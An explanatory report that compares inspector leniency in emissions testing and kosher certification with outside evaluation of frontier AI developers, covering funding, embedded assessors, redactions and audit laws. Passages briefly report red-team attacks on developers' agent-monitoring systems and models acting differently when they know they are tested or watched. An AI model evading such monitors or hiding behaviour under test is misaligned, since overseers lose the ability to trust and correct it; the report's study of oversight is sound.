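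To measure local competition, Bennett and colleagues counted the other stations within 0.2 miles (about two city blocks) of each station. Stations had an average of 1.6 such competitors, and nearly half had none. Each additional competitor raised the pass rate by an average of 0.089 percentage points. Since 93% of cars passed, one more competitor eliminated about one failure in 80. The first competitor had roughly three times the average effect, and the pass rate kept rising until a station had five or six competitors.

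Bennett and colleagues estimate that at least 39,000 more tests would have ended in failure if no station had had a competitor within 0.2 miles. That is only about 2% of the failures that stations recorded. Earlier studies, mostly of an older tailpipe test, estimated that stations falsely passed between 20% and 50% of the cars that should have failed. Most leniency therefore doesn't depend on having a competitor within 0.2 miles, perhaps because drivers will travel further than that for an easy test.

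### Cleaner cars or easier tests?

The effect remained after Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, the year of the test and the neighbourhood. These adjustments address the possibility that stations with many competitors test cleaner cars.

They also looked at 442 stations that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as police cars or a university's vans, and so have no customers to lose. Pass rates at these stations were not higher in crowded areas. They should have been if something other than competition for customers, such as mechanics learning tricks from their neighbours, had raised pass rates there.

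The best evidence of cheating comes from a rule that treated older and newer cars differently. After a mechanic erases the fault records, the car's computer needs many miles of driving to complete its self-checks. Cars from model years 1996 to 2000 could take the test with two self-checks incomplete, but later cars could have only one, which made the trick harder to use on them. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate of the older cars by about a quarter of a percentage point and had almost no effect on the newer ones. Cleaner cars are unlikely to explain why the effect nearly disappeared after model year 2000.

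Competition had no measurable effect on the pass rates of luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch stations. It affected stations in their first year about four times as much as established ones. New stations had to win customers quickly, since 40% of them stopped testing within a year. However, new stations with no competitors nearby were stricter than established ones, so newcomers were not simply less honest.

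These checks are better evidence that garages are lenient than that competition makes them so. Garages choose where to open and may cluster where drivers most want a false pass, which could produce the same results even if competition had little effect. Bennett and colleagues accept that, for this kind of reason, their results do not definitively prove that competition causes leniency.

### How Californian drivers chose stations

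Hubbard (2001), in *How Do Consumers Motivate Experts?*, had earlier studied how drivers chose test stations, using Californian tests from 1992. Drivers were 30% more likely to return to a station that had passed their car than to one that had failed it. They also tended to avoid stations that failed many cars. The state did not publish failure rates, so word of which stations were lenient seems to have spread informally.

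Hubbard calculated that failing one more car a month would eventually cost a station about $47 a month in profit from inspections. Bennett and colleagues' figures for repairs suggest the full loss could be larger.

California also had something close to a back-check. State officials tested about 2,500 randomly chosen cars a year at the roadside, with no penalty for drivers whose cars failed. In earlier work, Hubbard compared these results with those of private stations for similar cars, and estimated that inspectors' help cut the failure rate from about 40% to about 20%. However, newer cars tested at dealerships while a warranty covered emissions repairs failed as often as they did at the roadside. Inspectors were lenient only when the customer would have had to pay for the repair.

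### How kosher certification recovered from fraud

Shoppers usually can't tell by looking at or tasting a food whether it is kosher, meaning that it meets Jewish dietary law. In 1925, New York City's markets department estimated that 40% of the meat sold as kosher in the city was not. Trade and consumer groups put the figure at 50% to 65%. According to The Jerusalem Post's *Super supervisors*, in 1914 a group of poultry distributors paid for the murder of a retailer who had testified against them about price fixing. By the late 1930s, the city and state had 16 kosher inspectors for 18,000 food businesses.

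Lytton (2014), in *Competitive Third-Party Regulation*, credits private agencies with the recovery. Many companies had previously hired a local rabbi, paid him directly and printed a plain "K" on the package, so shoppers could not tell from the symbol who had inspected the food. The Orthodox Union (OU), a non-profit that expanded its certification business from 1950, used its own symbol instead. Food companies paid the OU's central office, and its inspectors earned a fixed salary whether or not a product passed. Companies still chose and paid their certifier, but the inspector's income no longer depended on the client.

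Other agencies copied this model. The United States now has more than 300 kosher certifiers, but the five largest control over 80% of the market and compete hard for clients. Lytton gives several reasons why this competition has not made them lenient:

- Food companies pay for certification because it sells food. One market analyst estimates that it accounts for 2% to 20% of a typical product's sales.
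- Agencies compete on their reputation for reliability, so they train their inspectors, supervise them closely and publish their own mistakes.
- Agencies depend on one another's work. If one certifies vanilla extract, another may have to rely on that decision when it certifies ice cream.
- A few large agencies can easily agree on common standards and spread the word about a careless rival.
- Observant shoppers read labels closely and report suspected errors. They are only about 8% of the people who buy food because it is kosher, but an agency's name depends on their opinion.

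Lytton also thinks shared beliefs matter. Many inspectors regard causing another Jew to eat non-kosher food as a grave sin, and they often live and pray among the people who buy the products. Thanassoulis (2022) offers some theoretical support. In his model, a market with many small firms is not vulnerable to misconduct if the ethical choice provokes an emotional response.

### The vinegar scandal

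*Chopped Herring and the Making of the American Kosher Certification System*, in the Jewish Review of Books, describes a 1986 scandal that shows how agencies check each other. A few days before Passover, a rabbi from the agency Star-K noticed jars of chopped herring in a Maryland supermarket. A rival agency had certified them, but they had no Passover label. He wanted to know whether their vinegar contained alcohol made from grain, which Passover rules forbid.

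He traced the alcohol to a French manufacturer, which told him it came from grapes. Grape products are kosher only if Jews make them, so the vinegar was not kosher at any time of year. Another agency, OK, had certified the alcohol by mistake, and other agencies had relied on its decision. Star-K alerted them, and they recalled ketchup, pickles, mustard and other products containing the vinegar. Companies had to throw away food worth millions of dollars.

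A competitor had exposed the error, whereas emissions stations in New York had little reason to expose one another's. But the discovery was partly luck. OK's director claimed that vinegar companies had been buying the same manufacturer's alcohol since 1980 with no supervision. Seven weeks after the discovery, shoppers still had no complete list of affected products, according to the president of a national synagogue organisation.

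The agencies responded by co-operating more. Their new trade association set up a system for sharing warnings, developed common standards, and wrote guidelines to discourage agencies from soliciting each other's clients. The agencies deliberately restrained the kind of competition that could have made them lenient, so free competition alone doesn't explain the high standards of kosher certification.

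### How strong the kosher evidence is

The evidence for leniency in emissions tests is much stronger than that for reliability in kosher certification. Lytton's account is a history of one industry, supported by interviews and a few figures. He could not compare otherwise similar agencies that faced different amounts of competition.

Many of the figures come from the kosher agencies themselves. The OU certifies about half a million products a year, investigates around 500 cases of questionable use of its symbol and takes action in about 50. The case counts include only problems that reached the OU, so they may miss forbidden ingredients that an inspector overlooked. Lytton argues that the agencies' willingness to publish embarrassing mistakes makes their figures more credible.

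New York State's inspections provide some outside evidence. Between 2005 and 2010, state inspectors visited nearly 900 food plants more than 3,700 times, found four violations of the kosher fraud law and issued 16 warnings. These numbers are reassuring, but they don't show how many errors a second expert inspection would have found. The checks ended in 2011, when the state dismissed all but one of its kosher inspection staff.

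Fraud may also have fallen in large part because the kinds of food being certified changed. The old scandals mostly involved meat, which is expensive to produce under kosher rules and easy to replace with cheaper non-kosher meat. Certifying a factory that makes thousands of jars of mustard adds very little to the cost of each jar, so the manufacturer saves little by cheating. Lytton acknowledges this and says none of his evidence about the agencies' effectiveness is conclusive.

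### Why the two markets differ

The inspected party chooses the certifier in both markets, but for different reasons.

| | Emissions tests | Kosher food |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the certifier? | A driver who needs a pass | A food company that needs a symbol shoppers trust |
| Do those who rely on the result want strictness? | Yes, but the state and the people breathing the air don't choose the station | Yes, and observant shoppers can buy another product |
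| How do errors come to light? | Mainly through state audits | Through rival agencies, shoppers and, until 2011, state inspectors |
| How much does one client matter? | Little, but nearly every client wants a pass | Little compared with the agency's reputation |

A pass from New York's most lenient emissions station is worth as much to a driver as a pass from its strictest, so stations can't win customers by being strict. Kosher certifiers can, because a respected symbol is worth more to a food manufacturer than a little-trusted one.

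Garages behave differently when customers want honesty. Rasch and Waibel (2015) used data from undercover checks of German garages and found that garages facing more competition were less inclined to overcharge. Overcharging hurts the customer who chooses the garage, whereas a false emissions pass hurts other people.

Certifiers can be lenient even when the people who rely on their certificates want strictness. Bond investors, for example, want accurate credit ratings, but the company that issues the bond usually chooses and pays the rating agency. Bennett and colleagues cite Becker and Milbourn (2011), who found that ratings rose after a third large agency entered the market.

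Errors also have to come to light in time. A food-safety auditor rated the Peanut Corporation of America "superior" shortly before its products caused a salmonella outbreak that killed nine people. Shoppers cared about salmonella, but they couldn't see the dead rodents that federal inspectors later found in the company's plants.

Lytton's other success story is Underwriters Laboratories (UL), which tests electrical and building products for fire safety. Manufacturers pay UL, and in its early decades it charged the same fee whether a product passed or failed. Fire insurers rely on UL's label and lose money if it is wrong, so they have a reason to want strict tests. They also investigate fires for signs that a certified product was at fault, which gives them a way to find errors.

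The size of each client matters less than how a certifier's strictness affects its business as a whole. An emissions station has hundreds of customers and can easily survive losing one, but it can't survive as the only strict station if most of them would leave. A kosher agency is in nearly the opposite position, because if it keeps one careless client, it could lose the trust that attracts all the others.

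### Would competition raise standards for AI verifiers?

Several proposals would create a market of independent verification organisations (IVOs), private bodies that a government would license to assess AI developers. *Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) proposes that governments set the required outcomes and make companies buy oversight from licensed private regulators. Clark works for Anthropic, a frontier developer. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes a voluntary version, in which certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of AI.

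Supporters argue that governments lack the expertise to write good technical rules and that competing verifiers would invest in better tests. Fathom, a non-profit that promotes IVOs, claims in *Designing Trustworthy Public-Private Verification Frameworks for AI Governance* that this competition "drives a race to the top on evaluations".

AI Frontiers' *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* objects that developers would typically choose and pay their own verifiers. That alone doesn't show the verifiers would be lax, since food companies also choose and pay their kosher agencies. But the proposed markets look more like emissions testing, because if a certificate from any licensed verifier brings the same legal benefit, a developer has little reason to pick a strict one. There are also few frontier developers, so each would be far more valuable to a verifier than one driver is to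 a garage.

Defenders of IVOs are aware of the danger. *Private Governance*, an episode of The Cognitive Revolution with Hadfield and Fathom's co-founder Andrew Freedman, lists a race to the bottom among certifiers as a key challenge. Their main answer is that the government would license the verifiers, audit them and remove bad ones. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require a Commerce Department official to write rules on verifiers' conflicts of interest, the minimum content of an assessment and the loss of a licence, according to *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*.

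New York already had most of these safeguards for emissions tests. It licensed the stations, prescribed the procedure and fixed the price. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 audits, some undercover, and revoked 66 licences and suspended 109. Pass rates still rose with competition, though licensing may have prevented worse leniency.

Minimum standards have stronger evidence behind them. Competition had almost no effect on the cars that faced the tighter rule on self-checks, which suggests that a precise test leaves competitors less room to be lenient. But that rule worked on a mechanical test with a clear result. Fathom praises the FRONTIER Act for not fixing a single testing method in law, so that verifiers can improve their methods. The same freedom would let a verifier choose an easier method, unless the government can tell an easier method from a better one.

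Hadfield and Clark would have the government judge verifiers by results, such as how many fraudulent transactions a bank's AI system approves. This could work well for common harms, because a lenient verifier's clients would soon have worse records than other verifiers' clients. It would work less well for catastrophes, which are so rare that a lenient verifier might keep a clean record for years.

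Competition among AI verifiers would be more likely to raise standards if the people who rely on them could tell which ones were strict and reward them, as shoppers who keep kosher do with certifiers' symbols. Fathom expects companies with good safety practices to gain a market advantage. That advantage would push verifiers to be strict only if large customers or insurers cared which verifier had signed the certificate.

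## Who evaluates AI models now, and what the evaluators depend on

In late 2026, frontier developers still largely decide which outsiders may examine their unreleased models. These outsiders get their money mainly from donations, contracts with AI companies, certification fees and taxes. Nearly all of those who study frontier models also depend on developers for access, and even a well-funded evaluator can't study a model that its developer keeps private.

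### Who pays the evaluators

METR, short for Model Evaluation and Threat Research, is a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of advanced AI systems. Its donors include foundations, individuals and the British government's AI Security Institute, and it earns a little from a contract with the European AI Office. METR has not accepted funding from AI companies, but it relies on "significant free tokens", meaning free use of their models, for its general research and engineering as well as for evaluations.

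METR has tightened its rules on donations. In *elizabethbarnes's quick takes*, its founder listed gifts from AI company employees among METR's conflicting incentives. METR was then open to such gifts if the donors were not senior decision-makers and supplied less than half of its funding. METR's *Why donate?* now rules out donations made or directed by employees of frontier AI companies. The stricter rule has not left METR short of money, as its *Updates* records commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026.

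Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has a similar arrangement for an assessment it is carrying out at OpenAI. According to *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, Transluce and its staff accept no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI covers computing costs and supplies devices and workspace.

Other evaluators work under contract for the companies they assess. In September 2026 Anthropic engaged the consulting firm Accenture to test its models and safeguards from inside the company. The two companies each expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for this work (Anthropic, *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, 2026). Anthropic is therefore paying its own evaluator, although it said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, 2026).

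Accenture could easily survive losing Anthropic as a client. Even if it received Anthropic's entire $1 billion in five equal yearly instalments, each $200 million payment would be about 0.3% of its roughly $70 billion annual revenue. The bigger conflict may be that Accenture also earns money by helping businesses adopt AI. In December 2025 it announced a partnership with Anthropic to bring Claude, Anthropic's model, to corporate customers, and planned to train about 30,000 staff to use it. A harsh report on Claude could also hurt that business.

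Two of the evaluators working at OpenAI also have commercial interests. Apollo Research, which tests whether models covertly work against their developers, offers a product called Watcher. If frontier developers became important customers for it, Apollo would face the same temptation as accountants who sold advice to the firms they audited. Goodfire sells tools for studying the internal workings of models. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion but was turned down. The refusal counts in Goodfire's favour, but a possible takeover is worth far more to an evaluator's owners than any audit fee.

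AI certifiers, like forest certifiers, earn their money from the firms they inspect. ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, sets out how an organisation should manage its AI, including who is responsible for risks and how it assesses them. Schellman, an American audit firm, certified Anthropic under the standard in January 2025. The certificate means that Anthropic has a system for managing risks, not that any particular model is safe.

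AIUC-1 is a newer standard for AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. A start-up, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, owns the standard and also arranges insurance for agents, while outside auditors such as Schellman do the inspections. Insurance gives the start-up a reason to be strict, because lenient certificates lead to more claims, much as fire insurers lose money if UL's label is wrong. But the scheme also grows by certifying more companies, which can choose a different certificate or none.

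Government institutes take no fees from developers. Ten members, including Britain, the United States, Japan and the European Union, belong to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), formerly the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In its best-practice guidance for third-party evaluators, NAAIMES (2026) describes its aims as building trust and supporting "confident adoption" of AI. An institute that wants people to adopt AI has some reason to report good news, even if no company pays it. The British institute also relies on developers' co-operation to test models before release.

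### METR's staff inside Anthropic

On 15 October 2026, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team had begun work with "employee-like access", an arrangement it compared to that of resident bank examiners. The team's six members have Anthropic equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic itself chose METR. Anthropic's other evaluators, including Accenture and the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, have less access and narrower rights to publish.

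Anthropic also said that an independent evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates and should not depend on that company financially or operationally. METR meets the financial condition, apart from the free tokens. The operational condition is harder for any embedded assessor to meet, because it works on the company's premises, uses the company's equipment and sees what the company lets it see.

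The terms improved during 2026. For an earlier review, described in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR read five passages that Anthropic had cut from the public version of a report, read a draft internal review, and received answers to more than two dozen questions. A later, more limited review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), was based only on Anthropic's internal report, and Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part. Anthropic did neither. The reviewers made minor changes after its feedback but did not change their conclusions.

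Under the new terms Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, as Boero (2026) noted in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, but it can require redactions. It soon did so with METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying this evidence could help other AI developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose the redactions, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

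A committee of British MPs then asked Anthropic about the redactions. In a letter of 4 December, Pip White, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, declined to supply the unredacted report. White (2026) accepted that this made it hard for others to verify METR's work and called it a trade-off the company was still assessing.

The reviewers who faced a possible veto therefore published everything they wrote, while the later team, which faced none, had to leave out much of its best evidence because it had seen far more confidential material. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety group Redwood Research, calls it "evidence-laundering" when a report's conclusion rests on facts that the report doesn't state. He doesn't mean this as a criticism, since an outsider's judgement of secret evidence may be better than no judgement. But leaving out those facts removes readers' best means of spotting leniency.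 Isman could compare forest auditors only because the FSC publishes their findings.

### OpenAI's four assessors

OpenAI has allowed outsiders to test early versions of its models since the launch of GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside tests in areas such as deception, cyberattacks and planning laboratory work. On 16 November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the four organisations that would work inside the company.

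Apollo is looking for signs that models try to subvert their developers' control, and Transluce is reviewing the tests OpenAI uses to detect problems such as deception. METR is examining misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. Goodfire is helping OpenAI's researchers monitor and debug training. Its work is mainly for OpenAI's own staff, and Mowshowitz thought it looked a lot like contract work.

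| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | "Employee-like" | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | A handful of models and selected internal tests |
| Length of the current arrangement | No end date announced | Four months | Six weeks |
| What the company can remove | Sensitive non-public information | Confidential information, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information, plus all results on internal-only models |
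| What the evaluator can disclose about its limits | Whether the company redacted anything and whether findings depended on it | How redactions affect its conclusions | Which requests for access OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI must approve each Transluce employee who takes part, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems. These checks are reasonable, but no audited company should be able to reject an inspector for being too strict. Transluce can take disputes to OpenAI's executives or to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the unredacted findings. The committee could notice if OpenAI had redacted something for the wrong reasons, but the public would have to trust it to act.

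Under an unusual restriction quoted by Mowshowitz, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions. The rule protects OpenAI from an employee's mistake or loose remark, but it also gives the company some control over what its staff can reveal. Social auditors in factories learned a lot from workers whose managers would not have confirmed what they said.

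OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication. Its principles for outside assessors, published in September, included time to fix problems before a report came out (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*). Such a delay is normal for security flaws, which criminals could otherwise exploit. For other findings, it could mean the public learns about a problem only after the model is on sale.

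The programme falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. Transluce says its own access is not comparable. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that many AI safety researchers were disappointed. Mowshowitz also judged that OpenAI had not kept Altman's promise, but welcomed the programme and called the four organisations good choices.

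If OpenAI dislikes an assessor's report, it can let a short pilot end rather than dismiss the assessor. OpenAI and Transluce intend to carry out a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not settled the details, so Transluce will be writing its first report while negotiating its next period of access. Anthropic's arrangement with METR has no announced end date, which should reduce the pressure on the assessor, but Anthropic also set it up voluntarily.

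### When access works like a fee

The condition under which leniency benefits an evaluator also applies to one that takes no fee, if the value of access replaces the value of the client. For example, a hypothetical nonprofit raises $20 million a year, half of it from donors who give because it can see inside AI companies. If it works inside two companies, each is worth about $5 million a year to it, or 25% of its income, which is the most that Jahn and colleagues thought any one client should contribute. Real evaluators face the same problem because there are so few frontier developers that losing access to one matters a great deal.

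Staff may want to keep their access for better reasons than money, and might soften one finding so that they can stay and catch something worse later. In a discussion under Buck Shlegeris's post, one reader compared evaluators to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that kept quiet about Enron because it was too valuable a client to lose. Shlegeris found the tension "pretty concerning", but said Redwood was mostly free of it. He said being shut out by AI companies would be "a bummer but by no means an existential threat", because Redwood doesn't depend much on official relationships with them.

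Evaluators who work only from public information don't risk losing access, but they have to decide what to assume about what a company keeps secret. According to Shlegeris, a project called AI Lab Watch at first gave Google a poor rating for security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind then considered the ratings less credible. If the raters had instead made their best guess, companies with something to hide would have gained by staying silent.

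An evaluator that depends on developers for access but not for fees is in some ways better protected than one they pay. A donor-funded evaluator has to please its donors, many of whom presumably give because they want to hear about problems. Developers also need well-known evaluators. If Anthropic cut off METR's access after a critical report, journalists and politicians would notice, whereas few people notice when a sawmill changes its certifier. A little-known evaluator would have less of this protection.

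### Findings the hosts did not want

METR's record is the best evidence that evaluators can criticise the companies they depend on for access. In March 2026 a METR employee spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's systems for monitoring its AI agents, and METR reported several new vulnerabilities. Seven months later, Anthropic gave METR much deeper access.

In October, METR published a similar test of OpenAI's monitoring, which one METR employee and one Redwood employee carried out. METR reported that they found several new weaknesses in three weeks. OpenAI nevertheless chose METR as an embedded assessor the following month and tentatively agreed to another assessment of its monitors.

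METR has also disagreed with Anthropic about how to judge the company's risks. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models of 15 July were low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed the company's own early warning threshold.

Part of this disagreement was about wording. In its public August report, Anthropic had said that AI was speeding up its research a great deal but had not yet doubled its pace. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic put its central estimate in the confidential report just below a factor of two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied a factor of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. METR needed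 access to the private report to make this correction.

This evidence has limits. Companies may welcome reports of vulnerabilities because they can then fix them. Anthropic also had less reason to dislike METR's finding that its models were improving about twice as fast as before, since its chief executive had been warning publicly about the same trend. None of these findings is known to have forced a company to cancel a valuable release, which would be a harder test of whether an evaluator could keep its access. And if an evaluator softened a finding, the public record would not show the original.

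### OpenAI and the FrontierMath benchmark

An earlier dispute was over undisclosed funding. In November 2024 Epoch AI, a nonprofit that studies trends in AI, introduced FrontierMath, a set of several hundred very difficult mathematics problems. On 20 December, OpenAI announced that its o3 model had solved about 25% of them, when no earlier model had solved more than 2%. Epoch updated its paper the same day to disclose that OpenAI had paid for the benchmark.

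OpenAI also had most of the problems and their solutions, though it had agreed verbally not to train its models on them. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known that OpenAI was involved. Epoch's contract had prevented it from disclosing the partnership until around the launch of o3. Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, admitted in January 2025 that this was a mistake and that Epoch should have negotiated harder for the right to tell contributors.

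Nobody showed that OpenAI had trained on the problems or that Epoch had made them easier. Late disclosure mattered because readers in December had no reason to ask about either possibility. The released version of o3 scored about 10% when Epoch tested it in April 2025. That score doesn't cleanly check OpenAI's earlier result, because OpenAI had tested an earlier version of the model, probably with more computing power, and the two tests used different sets of problems. Each of these differences could lower the score without anyone having cheated.

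Epoch promised to tell contributors about funding and access from the start, publicly described what OpenAI owned and could see, and withheld the solutions to about 50 problems so that it could test models on questions whose answers OpenAI did not have. Epoch AI's *Funders* now lists every donation of $70,000 or more, including a March 2025 grant for FrontierMath from the foundation Coefficient Giving. A published list does not remove a conflict of interest, but it lets readers look for one before they rely on a result.

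### The evaluators' own standard

Outside evaluators have tried to agree on terms they should all insist on. The AI Evaluator Forum, to which several of them belong, publishes AEF-1, a standard that sets minimum operating conditions for third-party evaluations. It covers the evaluator's independence, access and openness about its methods. METR contributed to the standard, according to its *Careers*. AEF-1 applies to the evaluation, so a model can't pass or fail it, whereas ISO 42001 and AIUC-1 set requirements for the company or product under inspection.

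Transluce plans to use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI. Readers can then compare these conditions with those of other evaluations and judge how much weight to give the results.

A common minimum could also make it harder for developers to shop around. If every respected evaluator insists on the right to disclose redactions, a developer can't avoid that condition by switching to another respected evaluator. Kosher agencies limited competition among themselves in a similar way after the vinegar scandal. But AEF-1 is voluntary, and a developer can still hire a firm that ignores it. An evaluator could also meet every AEF-1 condition and still choose an easy test.

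### Why an AI model is unlike a forest or a chimney

Only a handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and few evaluators have the skills and security to study them. An evaluator that offends one company can't easily replace it with another, and a company that wants a credible evaluator has few to choose from. Gujarat's reformers, by contrast, could choose from dozens of audit firms and assign them at random to hundreds of plants.

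AI models also change faster than evaluators can report on them. METR's review of Anthropic's models of 15 July came out on 5 November, 16 weeks later. A forest usually changes little in four months, but a developer may be using a different model by then. This is a good reason to place evaluators inside companies, where they can follow a model during training. But these evaluators need the company's continuing permission, so they stay dependent for longer than an inspector who visits once.

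Evaluators also lack a settled measure of what they are looking for, whereas a Gujarati auditor could compare smoke with a legal limit. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast, a judgement shared by most but not all of the staff who worked on the assessment. Both METR and Anthropic's researchers were uncertain how to interpret much of the evidence. When experts can reasonably disagree, it is hard to tell a lenient interpretation from an honest one. UK AISI says government institutes hope their new guidance will make evaluations more comparable.

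A model may also recognise a test and behave differently without anyone intervening, whereas in Gujarat it was the plant operators who could turn on their filters when they knew an auditor was coming. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) cites Apollo's earlier work with OpenAI, which showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being tested or watched. An honest evaluator could therefore report good behaviour that disappears in ordinary use. This is one reason embedded assessors want to read models' private reasoning and records of how they behaved at work, as well as their test answers.

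AI should be easier to check than factory pollution in one respect. Pollution changes from day to day, but a developer can keep an exact copy of a model, so a second evaluator could run the same test on it months later. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has argued that repeatable tests and expertise matter alongside access. A second evaluator would need the same version of the model, the same tools and as much computing power as the first. Otherwise the results could differ for innocent reasons, as they may have with o3.

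No published study has measured leniency among AI evaluators. Researchers have inferred it from the evaluators' incentives and from what happened in other industries. METR's reviews compare a company's account of itself with an outsider's, so they can show that the company was too lenient toward itself but not whether METR was too lenient toward the company. Measuring leniency would require comparing reports from two evaluators, one that needs the developer's goodwill and one that doesn't, and the developer would have to give both access to the same model and evidence.

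## Laws and pledges that make AI developers hire auditors

In July 2026, Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. That September, leaders of six technology companies signed a voluntary White House pledge to bring in outside auditors. A bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would go further by licensing the organisations that assess the largest developers. The European Union (EU) already relies on private inspectors for many risky products and is extending this system to some kinds of AI. All of these normally let the company choose and pay its own auditor, as sawmills do, but the requirements for auditors differ.

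| | White House Accord | Illinois act | FRONTIER Act's licensed verifiers | EU notified bodies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the auditor? | The company | The developer | The developer, from those the government has licensed | Usually the manufacturer |
| Who pays? | The company | The developer | The developer | The manufacturer |
| What counts as independent? | Undefined | An "independent third party" with technical expertise | Officials must find the verifier independent of the AI industry, under rules not yet written | No consultancy and no part in designing the product |
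| Who sees the report? | A committee of the company's board | The state and the public, with redactions | The government in full, and the public with redactions | The manufacturer, and authorities that ask for it |
| What happens to a lenient auditor? | Nothing specified | Penalties fall on the developer | It can lose its licence but is largely immune from lawsuits | It can lose its official status, and national courts may hold it liable |

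### The White House Accord

President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new official term for AI, according to Mascellino's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (2026). Under the two-page document, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator should then repeat that check, and an independent board committee should oversee everyone involved.

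webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026) reports that the outside auditor assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended". This task is narrow because each company designs its own controls, so an auditor could truthfully confirm that weak controls worked as intended.

The board committee receives the auditor's reports, which makes it harder for managers to hide bad news. But directors also have a duty to shareholders, and none of the four layers requires the company to show the reports to the government or the public.

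The Accord also does not define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that the Accord does not settle who may carry out an assessment or how to handle conflicts of interest, so two companies could keep the same promise with audits of very different rigour. A firm that helped design a developer's controls could also audit them. Desai runs Schellman, which certified Anthropic under ISO 42001 and would benefit from a rule that favoured accredited auditors, but the criticism fits the Accord's wording.

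The pledge creates no legal duties. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of its message as "police yourselves". The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law might make sense one day. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described the Accord as only "a start".

A government task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work on 15 October and has 120 days to settle how the government should handle AI. Its leaders warned companies that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", but they did not discuss any new laws or rules at their first official meeting, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). Two of its members run a working group on the Accord. It is unclear what they could do about a company that hired a lenient auditor.

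The Accord originally had no deadlines. On 3 December the task force met the six companies, and the White House announced that each would form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 (The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*). The companies are also to have minimum internal standards for their controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have a board committee review their compliance by that date.

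The deadline for hiring an auditor falls a month before the deadline for settling the standards that the auditor will check, so the developer and auditor may agree on the scope of the audit while the standards are still in draft. The board committee may also meet before the auditor has found anything. Stan notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (2026) that the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

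The Accord therefore still allows most of the arrangements that make auditors lenient. A company can hire a firm that already sells it advice, limit what the firm examines, and replace it after a harsh report. But the deadline makes the pledge easier to check, because journalists can ask each company in January whom it hired and on what terms.

### Illinois

Governor JB Pritzker signed the Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. From 1 January 2028, the act will require frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million to retain an independent third-party auditor every year. California and New York already had laws on the safety of frontier models, but neither law requires an independent audit, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a briefing from the law firm Skadden.

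The auditor examines whether the developer has complied with the act and whether its internal controls are adequate to ensure compliance. One of the act's main requirements is that the developer publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must include the thresholds at which the developer considers a model dangerous, but the developer sets those thresholds, and the audit does not test whether they are strict enough.

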